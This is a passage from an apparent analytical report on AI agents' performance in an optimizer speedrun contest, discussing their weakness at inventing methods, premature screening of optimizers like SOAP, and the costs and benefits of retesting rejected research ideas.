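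Prime Intellect's agents, which worked on the speedrun's optimizer contest, were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, and each of their best entries combined several published techniques. They were much weaker at inventing methods. When Prime Intellect required every idea in one session to pass a novelty check, none of the ideas improved on the baseline. The agents also overlooked close relatives of ideas they already had. NorMuon rescales Muon's update after a key step, and MuonEq rescales it before that step, but OpenAI's agent, Codex, took about 74 hours to get from testing NorMuon to testing MuonEq.

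The agents' choices also show how quick screening can discard a useful method. In the first session, they dropped the optimizers Shampoo and SOAP without properly retuning the learning rate. Both agents later used SOAP in their best entries, which took 2,930 and 2,950 steps. Human contributors had also submitted work based on SOAP, so the agents may have had help returning to it. Codex also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling, even though the ranking of optimizers can change late in training.

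The same agents rarely checked whether the changes they had kept were still useful. Prime Intellect had them remove components one at a time and, in the last session, also retune some settings. For the record entry, this saved about 20 steps, a third of its 60-step lead over the human record. These checks made up only about 5% of all runs.

These agents are from the first half of 2026, so the evidence that they are weak at new ideas may already be outdated. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

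### Whether cheap retests make misses harmless

If an agent has saved the code for every rejected idea, testing one again takes almost no human work, and a good idea rejected by mistake is only delayed until a later test catches it. In the earlier example of an idea worth 20 full tests a year, a laboratory that relied on one other group to rediscover it would wait five years on average and lose the equivalent of 100 full tests. If the laboratory instead retested its rejects every year, and each retest had an even chance of catching the idea, it would wait two years on average and lose the equivalent of 40. If a small test uses a hundredth of the resources of a full one, retesting 1,000 rejects twice would use the resources of 20 full tests, so a single such idea among them would justify the retests.

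The laboratory can save compute by retesting only the near misses. In the example with 1,000 ideas from the careful generator, 260 ideas score less than 1 percentage point below zero, including 38 of the 51 good ideas that the agent rejected. Retesting these 260 ideas takes 26% more experiments.

But if new ideas are very easy to generate, each retest replaces a test of a new idea. In the same example, a near miss has a 15% chance of being good, and a new idea has 16%. New ideas also vary more, so their potential gain is larger. If a perfect test screened out every harmful idea, the average gain would be 0.08 percentage points per new idea tested and 0.05 per near miss. The laboratory should therefore test new ideas first, as long as they are as good and as varied as the old ones.

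Idea generators may not meet that condition for long. Two of the three models in Si and colleagues' search soon stopped finding better ideas, and the model they trained ended up proposing mostly the same two ideas. Once a generator starts repeating itself, the archive of rejected ideas may be the better source. Rejected ideas are also worth retesting when the training recipe changes, because they may work with the new one. Retesting at the same small scale still won't reveal an idea that helps only large models.
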